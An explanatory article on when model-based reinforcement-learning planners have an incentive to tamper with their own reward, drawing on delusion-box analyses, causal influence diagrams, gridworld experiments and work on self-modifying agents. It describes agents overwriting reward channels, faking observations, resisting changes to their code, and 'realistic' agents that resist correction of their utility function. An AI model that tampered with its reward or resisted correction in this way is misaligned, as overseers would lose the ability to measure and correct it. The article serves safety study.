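# When model-based planners have an incentive to tamper with their own reward

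## What are a planner's world model, reward channel and reward tampering?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to maximise the total of a numerical score, called the reward. Reward tampering means raising this score by interfering with whatever produces it, rather than by doing the task the designer intended. For example, a cleaning robot might cover its camera so that the scoring program finds no dirt in the picture.

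Model-based planners are agents that predict the results of their actions and pick the actions whose predicted results score best. If a planner's predictions include the system that produces its reward, a plan that tampers with that system may score higher than a plan that does the task. Whether it does depends on the planner's design, especially on which reward it uses to score its predictions. Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, think the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter this problem, in 2007, while designing agents that could rewrite any part of their own code.

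### States, policies and planning

A state is the condition of the world at one moment. In chess, it is the position on the board. An action is anything the agent can do in that state, such as a legal move. After each action, the world enters a new state and the agent receives a reward, a single number. A chess program might get 0 throughout the game and then 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. A policy can be a lookup table, a neural network or a procedure that searches before every move.

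The agent maximises the total reward still to come, usually discounted so that a reward counts for less the later it arrives. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with a discount of 1 per cent per step, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17. A value function estimates the discounted total that the agent can expect from a given state. A chess program with a good value function can distinguish a strong position from a weak one long before the game ends.

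Many agents also keep a replay buffer, a store of past steps that the learning algorithm reuses many times. Each entry holds a state, the agent's action, the reward and the next state. *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (2019) points out that the buffer cannot be queried about a state it does not contain. A world model is the part of an agent that predicts future states or observations from past ones and from actions, and it returns a prediction, perhaps a poor one, even for situations the agent has never been in. For a board game, programmers can write the world model from the rules. Elsewhere the agent has to learn it, typically from the replay buffer. If the sensors show only part of the world, the agent also needs a belief state, an internal summary of what it can infer about the world from its history.

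Planning runs in a loop. Starting from the present state, the planner uses its world model to generate imagined rollouts, which are sequences of future states that come from the model and not from the world. It scores each rollout by adding up the rewards along it, often with a value function standing in for whatever lies beyond the last imagined step. It then takes the first action of the best-scoring plan, observes what really happens, and plans afresh. Everitt and Hutter write the score of a policy π as

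V^π = E[ R_{t+1} + R_{t+2} + … + R_m | s_t, π ],

that is, the expected sum of rewards from the next step to the final step m, given the current state s_t. Checking every possibility soon becomes hopeless, because the number of paths grows exponentially with the depth of the search, so practical planners often sample. Other designs move the planning into the background. There the learning algorithm trains a policy on imagined rollouts, and the agent acts straight from that policy without searching.

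In the formula, R could mean either the reward that the current scoring program would assign to an imagined state or the number that would actually reach the agent in that state. The two are the same as long as nothing disturbs the scoring program or its wiring.

### The reward channel

Textbook drawings show the reward as an arrow from the environment to the agent. The arrow assumes what *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020) calls "secure feedback", meaning that the reward the agent observes always matches the true reward, whatever the agent does. This is usually close enough to true for a board game inside a simulator. In a physical machine, the reward passes through a chain of parts, all of which are in the same world that the agent acts on. The reward channel is the whole chain between the world and the reward number that the agent gets.

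In the cleaning robot example, the state is the floor and any litter on it. A camera takes a picture of the floor, and a program computes a number from the picture, say minus one for every piece of litter in view. This program is the implemented reward function, the one currently running, which may differ from the one the designer intended. The number travels along a wire into the agent's memory, where it becomes the received reward. The agent stores it in the replay buffer, and the learning algorithm later uses it to train the policy, the value function and, in many designs, a reward predictor, which is a learned part that forecasts reward for imagined states. Some reward programs are themselves learned from people's ratings of the robot's work.

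| Link in the chain | What the robot could do to it | Type of interference |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | Sweep it | None; this is the task |
| Camera | Cover the lens, or hold up a photograph of a clean floor | Input tampering |
| Reward program | Edit it to return the maximum every time | Reward-function tampering |
| Number on the wire or in memory | Overwrite it | Reward-function tampering (of the program's output) |
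| Rewards stored as training data | Rewrite the old entries | Reward-function tampering (of the program's output) |
| Ratings that train the program | Submit its own ratings, or sway the people who rate | Feedback tampering |

Kumar and colleagues built a simulated world in which the agent can physically change its recorded reward. The current reward is the distance along one axis between two blocks on the ground, and a program sets it by moving one of them. If the agent pushes that block, the reward is wrong until the program next sets it. If the agent pushes the other block, the error is permanent, because the program keeps placing its block relative to where the other one used to be.

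### Tampering and gaming

Input tampering means feeding the reward function false information about the world without changing the function itself. Everitt and Hutter's example is an agent that glues a picture in front of its camera. A more extreme example from the older literature is the delusion box, a hypothetical device that lets an agent rewrite all its observations, including its reward.

Reward-function tampering means changing the program that computes reward, its output, or the feedback that trains it. Everitt and Hutter imagine an automated system administrator that notices, while inspecting a suspicious process, that one variable in memory tracks its own reward perfectly. It raises the variable far beyond its normal range and then encrypts the system so that nobody can lower it. They also describe a real bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code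 by making the right sequence of moves in the game. An agent could in principle use this bug to set the score directly.

Reward-function tampering is called feedback tampering when the reward program learns from people. One of Everitt and Hutter's hypothetical robots learns from a button on its head that the user is supposed to press, but it finds that it can press the button itself by banging its head against a wall. Another asks its user a leading question and trains on the predictable answer.

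Gaming, unlike tampering, leaves the reward channel intact. The designer's program computes the reward from true information and the agent receives it unaltered, but the designer wrote the wrong program. The standard example is a boat in a racing game that circles to collect bonus targets and never finishes the race. Everitt and Hutter describe ordinary work as changing reality to match the objective, and tampering as changing the objective to match reality. A gaming agent does the former, but its objective is flawed. Everitt and Hutter use "reward hacking" for both gaming and tampering, though other writers use it for gaming alone.

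The line is not always sharp. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking differently, into exploits of a flawed reward and exploits of bugs in the environment, and describes the boundary between them as fuzzy. The Super Mario bug shows why both ways of dividing reward hacking might be useful, since it is a bug in the environment that can end in a rewritten score. Kumar and colleagues also say that tampering is hard to define precisely, even where intuitions about single cases are clear. Who makes the change matters too. When a user edits the reward program to repair a mistake, Everitt and Hutter call that correction, even though a tampering agent might make an identical edit. A good design should at least tolerate correction.

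People use "wireheading" for several of these things. The word recalls experiments like the one James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954, in which rats could send current through an electrode in their own brains. In Everitt and Hutter's retelling, the rats kept pressing the button that delivered it and forgot to eat and sleep. Kumar and colleagues apply the word to an agent that learns to stimulate its reward mechanism directly. The online post *Clarifying wireheading terminology* lists four uses of the word (gaming, input tampering, changing the reward function, and altering the signal on its way into the learning algorithm) and proposes to keep it for the last. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) lists "reward tampering" and "wireheading" as separate categories among six.

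### Incentives and how to read them from a diagram

An agent has an incentive to tamper with its reward when doing so would raise the quantity it optimises. This depends on its objective and on how the world works. Whether the agent is able to tamper is a separate question. For example, a robot arm may be able to reach the keyboard of the computer that runs its reward program long before its planner can work out what to type. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, a post that accompanied the 2019 paper, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter judged that rewriting a game's score through a bug was beyond the reinforcement-learning agents of the time in most environments. That judgement is now out of date. Denison and colleagues found in 2024 that mild gaming in language models can generalise to reward tampering, which *The Troy Moment* (2026) cites as background to its own experiments.

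Everitt and Hutter study incentives because agents' capabilities keep changing. A designer can lock or encrypt the reward program, but Everitt and Hutter do not expect such defences to hold as agents become more capable. They would prefer an agent that has nothing to gain from tampering with the program. They grant that a real agent's behaviour also depends on its training algorithm, its data and even the random seed.

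The analysis uses causal influence diagrams, in which round nodes stand for events, square nodes for the agent's decisions, and diamond-shaped nodes for what the agent maximises (here, rewards). A solid arrow runs from a cause to its effect. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. Each time step has its own nodes, so the arrows never form a loop. For the cleaning robot, one chain of arrows leads from a decision through the state of the floor to the next reward. If the robot can alter its reward program, another chain leads from the same decision through the program to the same reward.

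We can find the possible incentives by following the arrows. The agent can influence only what is downstream of its decisions, and it can gain only from influencing what is upstream of a reward. So an event can be an instrumental goal, meaning something worth bringing about for the sake of reward, only if it is on a path from a decision to a reward. Rain may well affect the robot's reward, since visitors bring in mud, but it can't be an instrumental goal because no arrow leads from the robot's decisions to the weather.

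An agent has a weaker incentive to influence an event if every path from the event to the reward passes through one of the agent's own later decisions. The agent can then gain from the event only by being better informed when it decides. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a fitness tracker, where the incentive to influence the user's physical activity is for control, while the incentives that concern the step count and the tracker's firmware are only for information. Everitt and Hutter count only incentives for control as tampering incentives.

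A diagram can rule out an incentive but cannot prove that one exists. For diagrams with a single decision, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues say that an agent has an incentive to intervene on an event if being free to set that event would raise its best achievable score. They proved that a path from the event to a reward remains after deleting the irrelevant dotted arrows exactly when *some* assignment of probabilities and rewards to the diagram produces such an incentive. The incentive is therefore impossible without a path, but if there is a path, whether the incentive exists depends on the actual probabilities and rewards. Everitt and Hutter mention a simple case in which the path exists but the incentive does not. When the reward function already gives every state the maximum reward, the agent gains nothing by using the path through the reward program.

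*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) objects that the 2019 definition covers events the agent has no feasible way to bring about, and so overstates the incentives that shape its policy. Everitt and Hutter's requirement that the path begin at a decision excludes at least the most obvious of these cases. The analysis also depends on an accurate diagram. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) compared pairs of diagrams of the same situation and found that only the version with the full causal structure gave the correct incentives. If a designer leaves out the arrow from the robot's arm to the keyboard, the diagram will show no incentive to tamper, whether or not the robot has one.

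### The rocks-and-diamonds gridworld

Everitt and Hutter's running example is a small grid in the style of the puzzle game Sokoban, where the agent walks between squares and moves objects. The grid contains three rocks, one diamond and a goal area in the top right corner. In the basic version, the reward at each time step is the number of diamonds in the goal area minus the number of rocks there.

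The version for reward-function tampering adds two special tiles near the bottom of the grid. They stand for a reward program running on a computer somewhere in the agent's surroundings, and each holds one parameter of that program, either +1 or −1. The reward at time t is

R_t = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in goal area).

Θ_diamond starts at +1 and Θ_rock at −1, which gives the same rule as the basic version and reflects what the user wants. When the agent stands on a tile, that tile's parameter flips its sign. With all four objects in the goal area, the formula gives −2 under the starting values and 4 once the rock parameter has flipped. Everitt and Hutter assume that the parameters affect only the reward, not how the agent or the objects move, so the diagram has no arrow from the parameters to the rest of the state.

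The feedback tampering example uses a different grid. The user's true preferences about rocks and diamonds are set at random before each episode, and the agent can learn about them from two figures in the grid, an expert who reports the true values and a fool who is happy with anything and reports +1 for both. In their post, Everitt and colleagues use another layout, which borrows a mechanism from the puzzle game Baba Is You. Words on the grid spell out the reward rule, and the agent can change the rule by pushing a word. This grid has more rocks than diamonds.

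## What do the delusion-box results show?

A path in an influence diagram does not show whether an agent would gain from tampering. Ring and Orseau (2011) examined this for four idealised planners in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* by comparing the expected value of tampering with the expected value of leaving the inputs alone. They argue that every planner except the one that values only knowledge will tamper once it is confident enough that it can.

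### The universal agent

Ring and Orseau modelled their agents on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent with unlimited computing power and very few assumptions about its environment. At each step the agent outputs an action a and receives an observation o, and the history h is the record of all actions and observations so far. The agent treats every possible environment as a computer program that turns actions into observations. Each program starts with a prior probability (in AIXI, shorter programs get a higher one), and the agent discards a program as soon as it conflicts with the history. The remaining programs form its world model, which gives the probability ρ(o | ha) that observation o will follow action a after history h.

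A utility function u gives each history a score, and a horizon function w sets how much a score counts depending on how far ahead it lies. The agent takes the action with the highest value v, where

v(ha) = Σ_o ρ(o | ha) v(hao)

v(h) = w(t, |h|) u(h) + max_a v(ha).

Here t is the step at which the agent is deciding and |h| is the length of the history it is scoring. The value of an action is the average value of the histories it might lead to, and the value of a history is its weighted score plus the value of the best next action. The agent therefore searches the whole tree of possible futures. No real computer could do this, but Ring and Orseau wanted an agent guaranteed to find the best strategy, and only an incomputable agent can guarantee that.

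Their four agents all plan in this way and differ only in u and w.

| Agent | Score of a history | Future steps that count | Uses the box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward in the latest observation, from 0 to 1 | All steps up to m ahead, equally | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step where the observations meet the goal (at most once), otherwise 0 | All, but half as much for each step of delay | Yes |
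| Prediction-seeking | 1 for a correct prediction of the next observation, otherwise 0 | All steps up to m ahead, equally | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | Minus the probability that the agent's prior gave to the history | Only the step m ahead | Not consistently |

### How the box works

Ring and Orseau split the environment into an inner environment, where the task is, and the delusion box, which sits between the inner environment and the agent and can alter whatever passes through it. Each action then has two parts. One goes to the inner environment in the usual way, for example to move a robot's arm. The other is a program d that the box runs. If the inner environment sends the observation oᵉ, the agent receives

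o = d(oᵉ).

The box is a function from observations to observations, and the agent can rewrite its program at every step. The initial program passes every observation through unchanged. The inner environment has no access to the program, so it cannot react to what the agent does with the box.

In this model the reward is one part of the observation, so a reward-seeking agent can overwrite it and leave the rest unchanged, much as the cleaning robot might overwrite the number on the wire while its camera keeps working. Later writers often mean something broader by a delusion box. In their 2019 paper, Everitt and Hutter describe an AI that builds one around both itself and its reward program, which then computes rewards correctly from false observations. That AI would lose its view of the world, whereas an agent that overwrites only the reward loses nothing.

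### The threshold for a reward-seeking agent

Let P be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and let r be the average reward per step it can get without using the box. All values below are averages per step, so the maximum is 1.

If the agent programs the box to output a reward of 1, it gets 1 in the case where the box exists and at least 0 in the case where it doesn't. So

value with the box ≥ P.

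If the agent leaves the box alone, it gets r in the case where the box exists. In the other case it gets at most 1. So

value without the box ≤ P × r + (1 − P) = 1 − P(1 − r).

The agent must prefer the box once P is greater than 1 − P(1 − r), which rearranges to

P > 1 / (2 − r).

An agent that gets no reward from its task (r = 0) will use the box by the time its credence passes 0.5. The threshold is 1/1.5, or about 0.67, for r = 0.5 and 1/1.1, or about 0.91, for r = 0.9. For example, if r = 0.9 and the agent's credence is 0.95, the box is worth at least 0.95, while leaving it alone is worth at most 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.905. The threshold approaches 1 as r does, because an agent that already gets the maximum reward has nothing to gain from the box.

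These thresholds are upper limits, and an agent might well switch at a lower credence. The derivation favors honesty because it assumes that an honest agent gets a perfect reward in a world without a box, and that an agent that tries to use a box that isn't there gets none. If the honest agent instead earns r in both worlds, the threshold falls to r, which is 0.5 rather than 0.67 in the middle case. If a failed attempt also loses the agent no reward, any credence above zero is enough for it to switch.

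*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) proves a similar result for a simpler case. The proof assumes that one tampering action is available in every state and always brings the maximum expected reward of 1, while no task action brings more than some r below 1. Let γ be the discount factor, which multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. An agent that tampers forever gets 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). An agent that does the task once and then acts as well as possible gets at most r + γ/(1 − γ). Tampering therefore earns at least 1 − r more, whatever the value of γ. Ring and Orseau's bounds give the same margin when P = 1.

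### Goals, predictions and knowledge

The goal-seeking agent has no reward to overwrite, but its goal is defined by its observations alone. If a chess program's goal is to see a screen that announces its victory, the box can draw that screen. Suppose the shortest series of observations that meets the goal takes n steps to fake, and the real task takes l steps. Since the score halves with each step of delay, faking is worth at least P × 2⁻ⁿ and the real task at most 2⁻ˡ. The agent will therefore use the box by the time P exceeds 2ⁿ⁻ˡ, and the box has no advantage only when the real task is as quick as the fake. With a two-step fake and a ten-step task, the threshold is 1/256, so a credence of 0.4 per cent is enough.

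The argument about prediction depends on how fast the agent learns. Each time it predicts wrongly, it can discard at least half, by probability, of the environments it still considered possible. It therefore makes about −log₂(p) errors before identifying an environment with prior probability p, or about 10 errors if p is 1/1024. The class of all environments with a box has a higher prior probability than the one true environment, so the agent needs fewer errors to learn that there is a box than to learn how the world behind it works. It can then make the box send an endless string of zeros, which it can predict without ever making another error.

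The knowledge-seeking agent instead wants observations it finds improbable. Ring and Orseau treat environments as deterministic programs, so an improbable history has ruled out many of them. A fake observation teaches the agent little because the agent wrote the program that produced it, and the most it can learn is that it has a delusion box. Real observations can go on ruling out environments until only the true one is left. Ring and Orseau argue this for an ideal agent that can already foresee what its actions will lead to, and they expect an agent that has to learn this to behave similarly. Even for the ideal agent, they claim only that it will not use the box "consistently".

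*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) concludes that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. This seems too optimistic, because the agent's refusal to use the delusion box depends on the box being unable to produce random observations, as Hibbard (2014) points out in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. If the box can produce them, it gives the agent an unlimited supply of improbable histories without the agent having to observe the world.

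Experiments support the worry about noise. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, built small approximations of AIXI and related agents. Two of them, like Ring and Orseau's agent, sought observations to which their models assigned low probability. When Aslanides put a source of random noise in their grid, they stayed with the noise and stopped exploring. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, had already designed an agent that does not count noise as information, and it explored normally in Aslanides's test. In a maze whose only randomness came from a reward dispenser, it covered nearly 99 per cent of the squares within 200 steps, compared with about 87 per cent for the better of the other two.

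This repairs the agent's curiosity but does not make it useful for anything else, because its objective leaves no room for another task. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) seeks a solution for agents that people design for many purposes, and proposes computing utility from the agent's learned model of the environment.

### When the environment can change the agent's code

The agents so far are immortal, and as Ring and Orseau say, they have nothing to lose by using the box. Their second result concerns agents that do. They put the agent's code inside the inner environment, which can now read and rewrite it. An infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs whatever code is stored there. Each action gains a third part, in which the agent proposes its code for the next step, and each observation includes the code that results.

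Ring and Orseau compare the reward-seeker with a survival agent, which scores 1 whenever its code is still the original and 0 whenever it isn't. They argue that the two behave identically under special conditions:

- The code can only ever be the original or a "simpleton", a program that always takes the same action, keeps itself in place and has the box output 0.
- The agent can fake its reward and still receive everything that the inner environment sends, including the true reward.

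The best reward-seeker always sets its reward to 1 while it has its original code, and the reward is always 0 if the simpleton replaces it. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the code is intact, which is how the survival agent's score works. Both agents also look equally far ahead, so they optimise the same quantity and choose the same actions.

A reward-seeker with a delusion box can still be dangerous, because it has a strong interest in stopping anyone from changing its code even after it loses all interest in its task. Ring and Orseau compare its use of the box to human drug use, but they note that the agent can still reason and receive information from the world.

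It is less clear how far this carries over to other cases. The result depends heavily on the simpleton, which turns every change of code into a total loss of reward. If the replacement program also told the box to output 1, the reward would be the same before and after the change, and the agent would have no reason to resist it. Ring and Orseau's argument covers only this special case, and only an agent that already knows its environment. They think the result has a more general meaning and that a learning agent should behave like the ideal one in the limit.

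The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker can benefit from the box only by replacing their real observations, so they can't watch for threats while they use it. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeker might first seek a safe state by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and only then use the box. It might also pursue its goal honestly. The prediction-seeker is worse off because the information that would keep it safe also brings prediction errors. The knowledge-seeker has to keep its code intact to learn, but survival alone doesn't bring it new knowledge, so it doesn't behave just like a survival agent.

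### Which assumption does the work?

Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and support them with "arguments", giving proofs only where they could. Hibbard agrees that the arguments are not complete proofs, although they look formal. The argument about the reward-seeker is probably the most solid, since its inequalities hold whatever the details of the environment. It assumes that the agent has learned that the box exists, that it plans optimally, and that its utility is the reward it receives.

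Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored its environment and believes in the box strongly enough for their argument to hold. A real agent might stop exploring before then. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the survival agent's code for one step whenever it takes a certain action. Once the agent finds such an environment likely enough, it never tries that action again, so it would not notice if the action later became safe. Aslanides gave an AIXI-type agent a strong initial belief that the squares next to it were traps. The agent expected to lose 5 points per step in a trap and only 1 by waiting, so it stayed in its corner for the whole simulation, although the grid contained no traps. An agent with similar beliefs about the box would leave it alone, but only because it had not learned what the box does.

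Optimal planning matters less for the threshold, because a planner only has to tell which of two courses of action is better. Hibbard also notes that the argument does not depend on how the agent arrives at its probabilities, so it applies well beyond AIXI. The survival result does need an optimal agent, because an agent that sometimes failed to set its reward to 1 would break the exact match between reward and intact code.

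The delusion-box results depend on the assumption that the agent's utility is the reward it receives. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) separates two quantities. The inner reward is what an honest judge would give for the state of the world. The received reward is the output of a delusion function applied to the inner reward, and this function can return the maximum whatever the judge gives. The paper then defines a reward-seeking agent, which maximises the expected received reward, and a utility agent, which maximises the expected value of the state itself.

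In their chess example, a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. Suppose the agent would win 60 per cent of its games and lose the rest, so that honest play is worth 0.2, and that it could rig its sensor to report a win every time but would lose the game by doing so. Tampering is then worth 1 to the reward-seeker, which tampers, but −1 to the utility agent, which plays chess. Both agents can have the same world model and planner, and both can be certain that the sensor can be rigged. Better planning doesn't stop the reward-seeker from tampering. Ring and Orseau remark that even Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which rewrites its own code only after proving that this will raise its expected reward, would use the box.

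Africa and Ting tested something close to this assumption by training two small language models that graded their own answers. In one condition the grade was the reward, and in another the reward came from an outside measure of quality. On a summarising task, the models overrated their answers in both conditions, by about 0.92 (on a scale from 0 to 1) when the grade was the reward and by about 0.55 when it wasn't. The models learned by trial and error rather than by planning, so the experiment supports the point about received reward but not the threshold.

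However, an agent that needs its observations in order to act has some reason to keep them accurate. A cleaning robot that covers its camera may get more reward because the floor appears clean, but it can no longer see the stairs. Hibbard argues that almost any agent will seek better observations, since they lead to better predictions and so to higher utility. Everitt and Hutter find the same reason in their diagrams, where one path runs from an observation through the agent's next decision to a later reward.

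This protection is weak, however. Everitt and Hutter note that it disappears if the agent and the reward program use different observations, because the agent can then corrupt the program's observations without corrupting its own. It does not apply to Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker, which changes only the reward. The protection may also end once the agent has nothing left to do. Everitt and Hutter imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver and uses it to appear to be at its destination. The car then stops driving, so it has little use for an accurate position.

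### Demonstrations in small gridworlds

A few early experiments tested real planners in this situation. Aslanides included one in AIXIjs, the software described in the 2016 thesis. The agent walks through a maze looking for a dispenser that gives a large reward with some probability. It senses only whether each of the four neighbouring squares is a wall, and it loses points for moving and for bumping into walls. It plans six steps ahead using Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures instead of checking all of them.

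Aslanides added a blue "self-modification" tile to the maze. If the agent steps on it, every later reward becomes the largest whole number JavaScript can safely handle, about 10¹⁶. At first, the agent searched for the dispenser as usual. Once it was within six steps of the blue tile, it gave up the search and went straight to the tile. After that, every action brought the maximum reward, and the agent did nothing useful.

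Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, extended this demonstration to four versions of the tile, on square grids with sides of 7 to 20 squares:

| What the tile changes | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|
| Reward signal | Every reward it receives is the maximum (Aslanides's version) |
| Reward function | Every state earns the maximum |
| Observations | It seems to be surrounded by reward dispensers wherever it goes |
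| Observation function | Every location produces the observation of a dispenser |

The agent used all four versions of the delusion box. It sometimes missed the opportunity because its computing power was limited, but Majha and colleagues found that it tampered consistently once they let it plan far enough ahead. They give no success rates. Losing its view of the maze did not stop the agent from using the two versions that change what it sees, because it no longer needs accurate observations once every square appears to give reward.

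Majha and colleagues had also predicted from causal diagrams that an agent will have no reason to change its observations if its reward doesn't depend on them. Testing that prediction would have been more informative, but the diagrams imply that the agent will use all four tiles the researchers describe.

The experiments confirm that an approximate planner can behave as Ring and Orseau argued, at least when tampering is easy to find. They don't test whether an agent would discover the box on its own. Majha and colleagues state that the agent knows the contents of every square from the start, except for the position of the dispenser, and it could hardly head for the blue tile as soon as it came into range unless its model already predicted the tile's effect. The size of the reward for tampering also makes the choice very easy. If the agent could earn 1,000 points per step without tampering,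 a reward of 10¹⁶ would be worth pursuing at a credence of one in ten trillion, far below the thresholds that apply when rewards cannot exceed 1.

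## Does it matter which reward function a planner uses to score the future?

Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker tampers because it scores each possible future by the reward it would receive there. A planner can instead score every future with the reward function it has while planning. Such a planner may foresee exactly what tampering would do and still gain nothing from it. However, some planners of this kind have a reason to stop their users from correcting the function.

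### Two ways to add up future reward

Consider a planner at time t that looks ahead to step m. S_i is the state at step i, Θ_i stands for the parameters of the reward function at step i, and R(S; Θ) is the reward that a function with parameters Θ gives to state S. In realised-reward optimisation, the planner maximises the expected value of

R(S_{t+1}; Θ_{t+1}) + R(S_{t+2}; Θ_{t+2}) + … + R(S_m; Θ_m).

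In current-reward-function optimisation, it maximises the expected value of

R(S_{t+1}; Θ_t) + R(S_{t+2}; Θ_t) + … + R(S_m; Θ_t).

The formulas differ only in the subscript of Θ. The realised reward is the reward the channel would deliver at each future step, including after tampering. Everitt and Hutter call it the "observed reward". The similar phrase "realisable reward function" does not seem to have an established meaning in this literature.

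Suppose the cleaning robot's program gives a reward of 1 for every step on which the floor is clean and 0 otherwise. Ten steps remain. Cleaning takes four of them and leaves the floor clean for the last six. Editing the program so that it always gives 1 takes one step.

| Plan | Realised reward | Score under the current function |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the floor | 6 | 6 |
| Edit the program, then do nothing | 9 | 0 |
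| Edit the program, then clean | 9 | 5 |

A robot that optimises realised reward will edit its reward program and then have no reason to clean, while a robot that scores futures with its current reward function will clean straight away. The second robot's world model may predict the edited program perfectly, but the robot doesn't use that program to compute its scores.

*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) describes this as the difference between simulating evaluations and evaluating simulations. It proves that a future in which every reward is at its maximum is optimal for an agent that optimises received reward, even if tampering produced those rewards. For an agent that scores futures with its current reward function, the same future is optimal only if that function rates it as optimal.

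An influence diagram shows what the change removes. When the agent optimises realised reward, its first action A_1 can affect the next reward R_2 along two paths:

- A_1 → S_2 → R_2, where the agent changes the world
- A_1 → Θ_2 → R_2, where the agent changes the reward function

Under current-reward-function optimisation, R_2 depends on Θ_1 instead of Θ_2, so the path through the reward function disappears. Everitt and colleagues point out in their post that the agent would still benefit if Θ_1 were different. But Θ_1 comes before A_1, so the agent's action cannot change it.

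The change also removes the incentive to overwrite the number on the wire, because the planner computes its scores from imagined states and ignores the number that would arrive. The incentive for input tampering remains, because if the robot's program works from camera pictures, it will score a photograph of a clean floor as highly as a clean floor. Gaming also remains possible, since applying a badly written program to the future doesn't correct its errors. The planner also needs query access, meaning that it can evaluate the reward function on states it has only imagined.

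### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite its own code, including the part that approves rewrites. Everitt and Hutter cite a 2007 version of this work as the origin of current-reward-function optimisation.

The machine runs an ordinary problem solver alongside a proof searcher. The searcher starts from axioms about the hardware, the initial software, the environment and the utility function u. It tries out candidate programs and looks for a proof that

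u(switching to the new program) > u(continuing with the present one).

The machine switches only when it has such a proof. Because keeping the current program leaves open the chance of finding a better replacement later, the proof also shows that switching now is better than waiting.

Both sides of the inequality use the utility function that the machine has before the switch. A new program could contain a utility function that returns the maximum for everything, but the machine could adopt that program only after proving that the old function favours the switch. Hibbard notes that Schmidhuber drew this conclusion in 2009.

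This protects u, but not necessarily the reward channel. In Schmidhuber's main example, u is the expected sum of the reward inputs the machine will receive during the rest of its life. A machine with this utility function has no reason to replace it, but has a strong reason to take control of the inputs. That would explain Ring and Orseau's remark that a Gödel machine would use the delusion box. Everitt and Hutter made a similar point in 2018 about agents that maximise received reward and foresee changes to themselves. Such an agent will preserve its aim of maximising the numbers it receives, but not the program that computes them. To protect the program, the planner has to apply it to imagined states and treat the result as its utility.

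Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent systems in general will try to preserve their goals, because a goal is more likely to come about if later versions of the system still pursue it. Hibbard proved a version of this, showing that a policy never modifies itself if it accepts only changes that strictly increase its value. The proof doesn't cover agents that might also adopt a change they consider equally good. Schmidhuber had described a variant of his machine that accepts any rewrite it can prove to be no worse.

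### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gave a more general proof and identified two designs for which goal preservation fails. In its model, an agent can rewrite itself at every step. Each action has one part that affects the world and another that selects the agent's utility function for the next step. In a second version, the agent selects its next policy directly. Utilities lie between 0 and 1 at each step, and γ is again the discount factor.

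Their example is a chess program that enters its moves through a text interface. A bug in the interface lets the program type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it does this depends on how it evaluates the future.

| Agent | Utility function it uses for a future step | Policy it expects to follow later | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it would have by then | Its present or its future policy | It cares only about surviving to enjoy its new utility |
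| Ignorant | The present one | Its present policy | It damages itself by accident |
| Realistic | The present one | The policy it would have by then | It resists correction |

The hedonistic agent evaluates the future with its future utility function, so it types the command. Doing so gives it a utility of 1 at every step, for a total discounted value of 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible. Everitt, Filan and colleagues note that the agent does this even if it correctly predicts how its later behaviour will change.

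The ignorant agent is indifferent to typing the command, so it might or might not do it. It assumes that it will keep following its present policy whatever it does to itself, so two plans with the same chess moves have the same value even if one includes the command. An agent will typically be ignorant in this sense if its designers assumed that its actions can affect only the outside world.

The realistic agent doesn't type the command. It predicts that its successor would be satisfied with any move and so would win fewer games. Because it still evaluates those games with its current reward function, it counts the losses against the plan.

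The proof for the realistic agent works step by step. Suppose the agent has acted optimally by its original utility function up to some step, and could now switch to a policy that would do worse by that function after at least one possible observation. The agent gives every observation a nonzero probability, so the switch would lower the expected value of its plan, and an optimal agent won't make it. The next policy must then also be optimal, and the same argument applies to each later step.

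This result covers every optimal policy, even if the agent breaks ties at random, whereas Hibbard's covers one particular policy. It still allows harmless changes, such as a rewrite that makes the same decisions with less computation. It also allows the agent to adopt a policy that would behave badly in situations the agent will never reach. The theorem doesn't cover changes to the chess interface that make a loss look like a win, because those changes corrupt the agent's observations and leave the utility function unchanged.

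Everitt, Filan and colleagues also list disadvantages of realistic agents. If the original utility function was wrong, the agent will resist attempts to repair it. If the designers intended the utility function to improve as the agent learned more about people's values, the agent will have an incentive to modify itself to stop learning. It may also remove any exploration its designers built in, since exploring usually lowers its expected utility.

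### Planners that make mistakes

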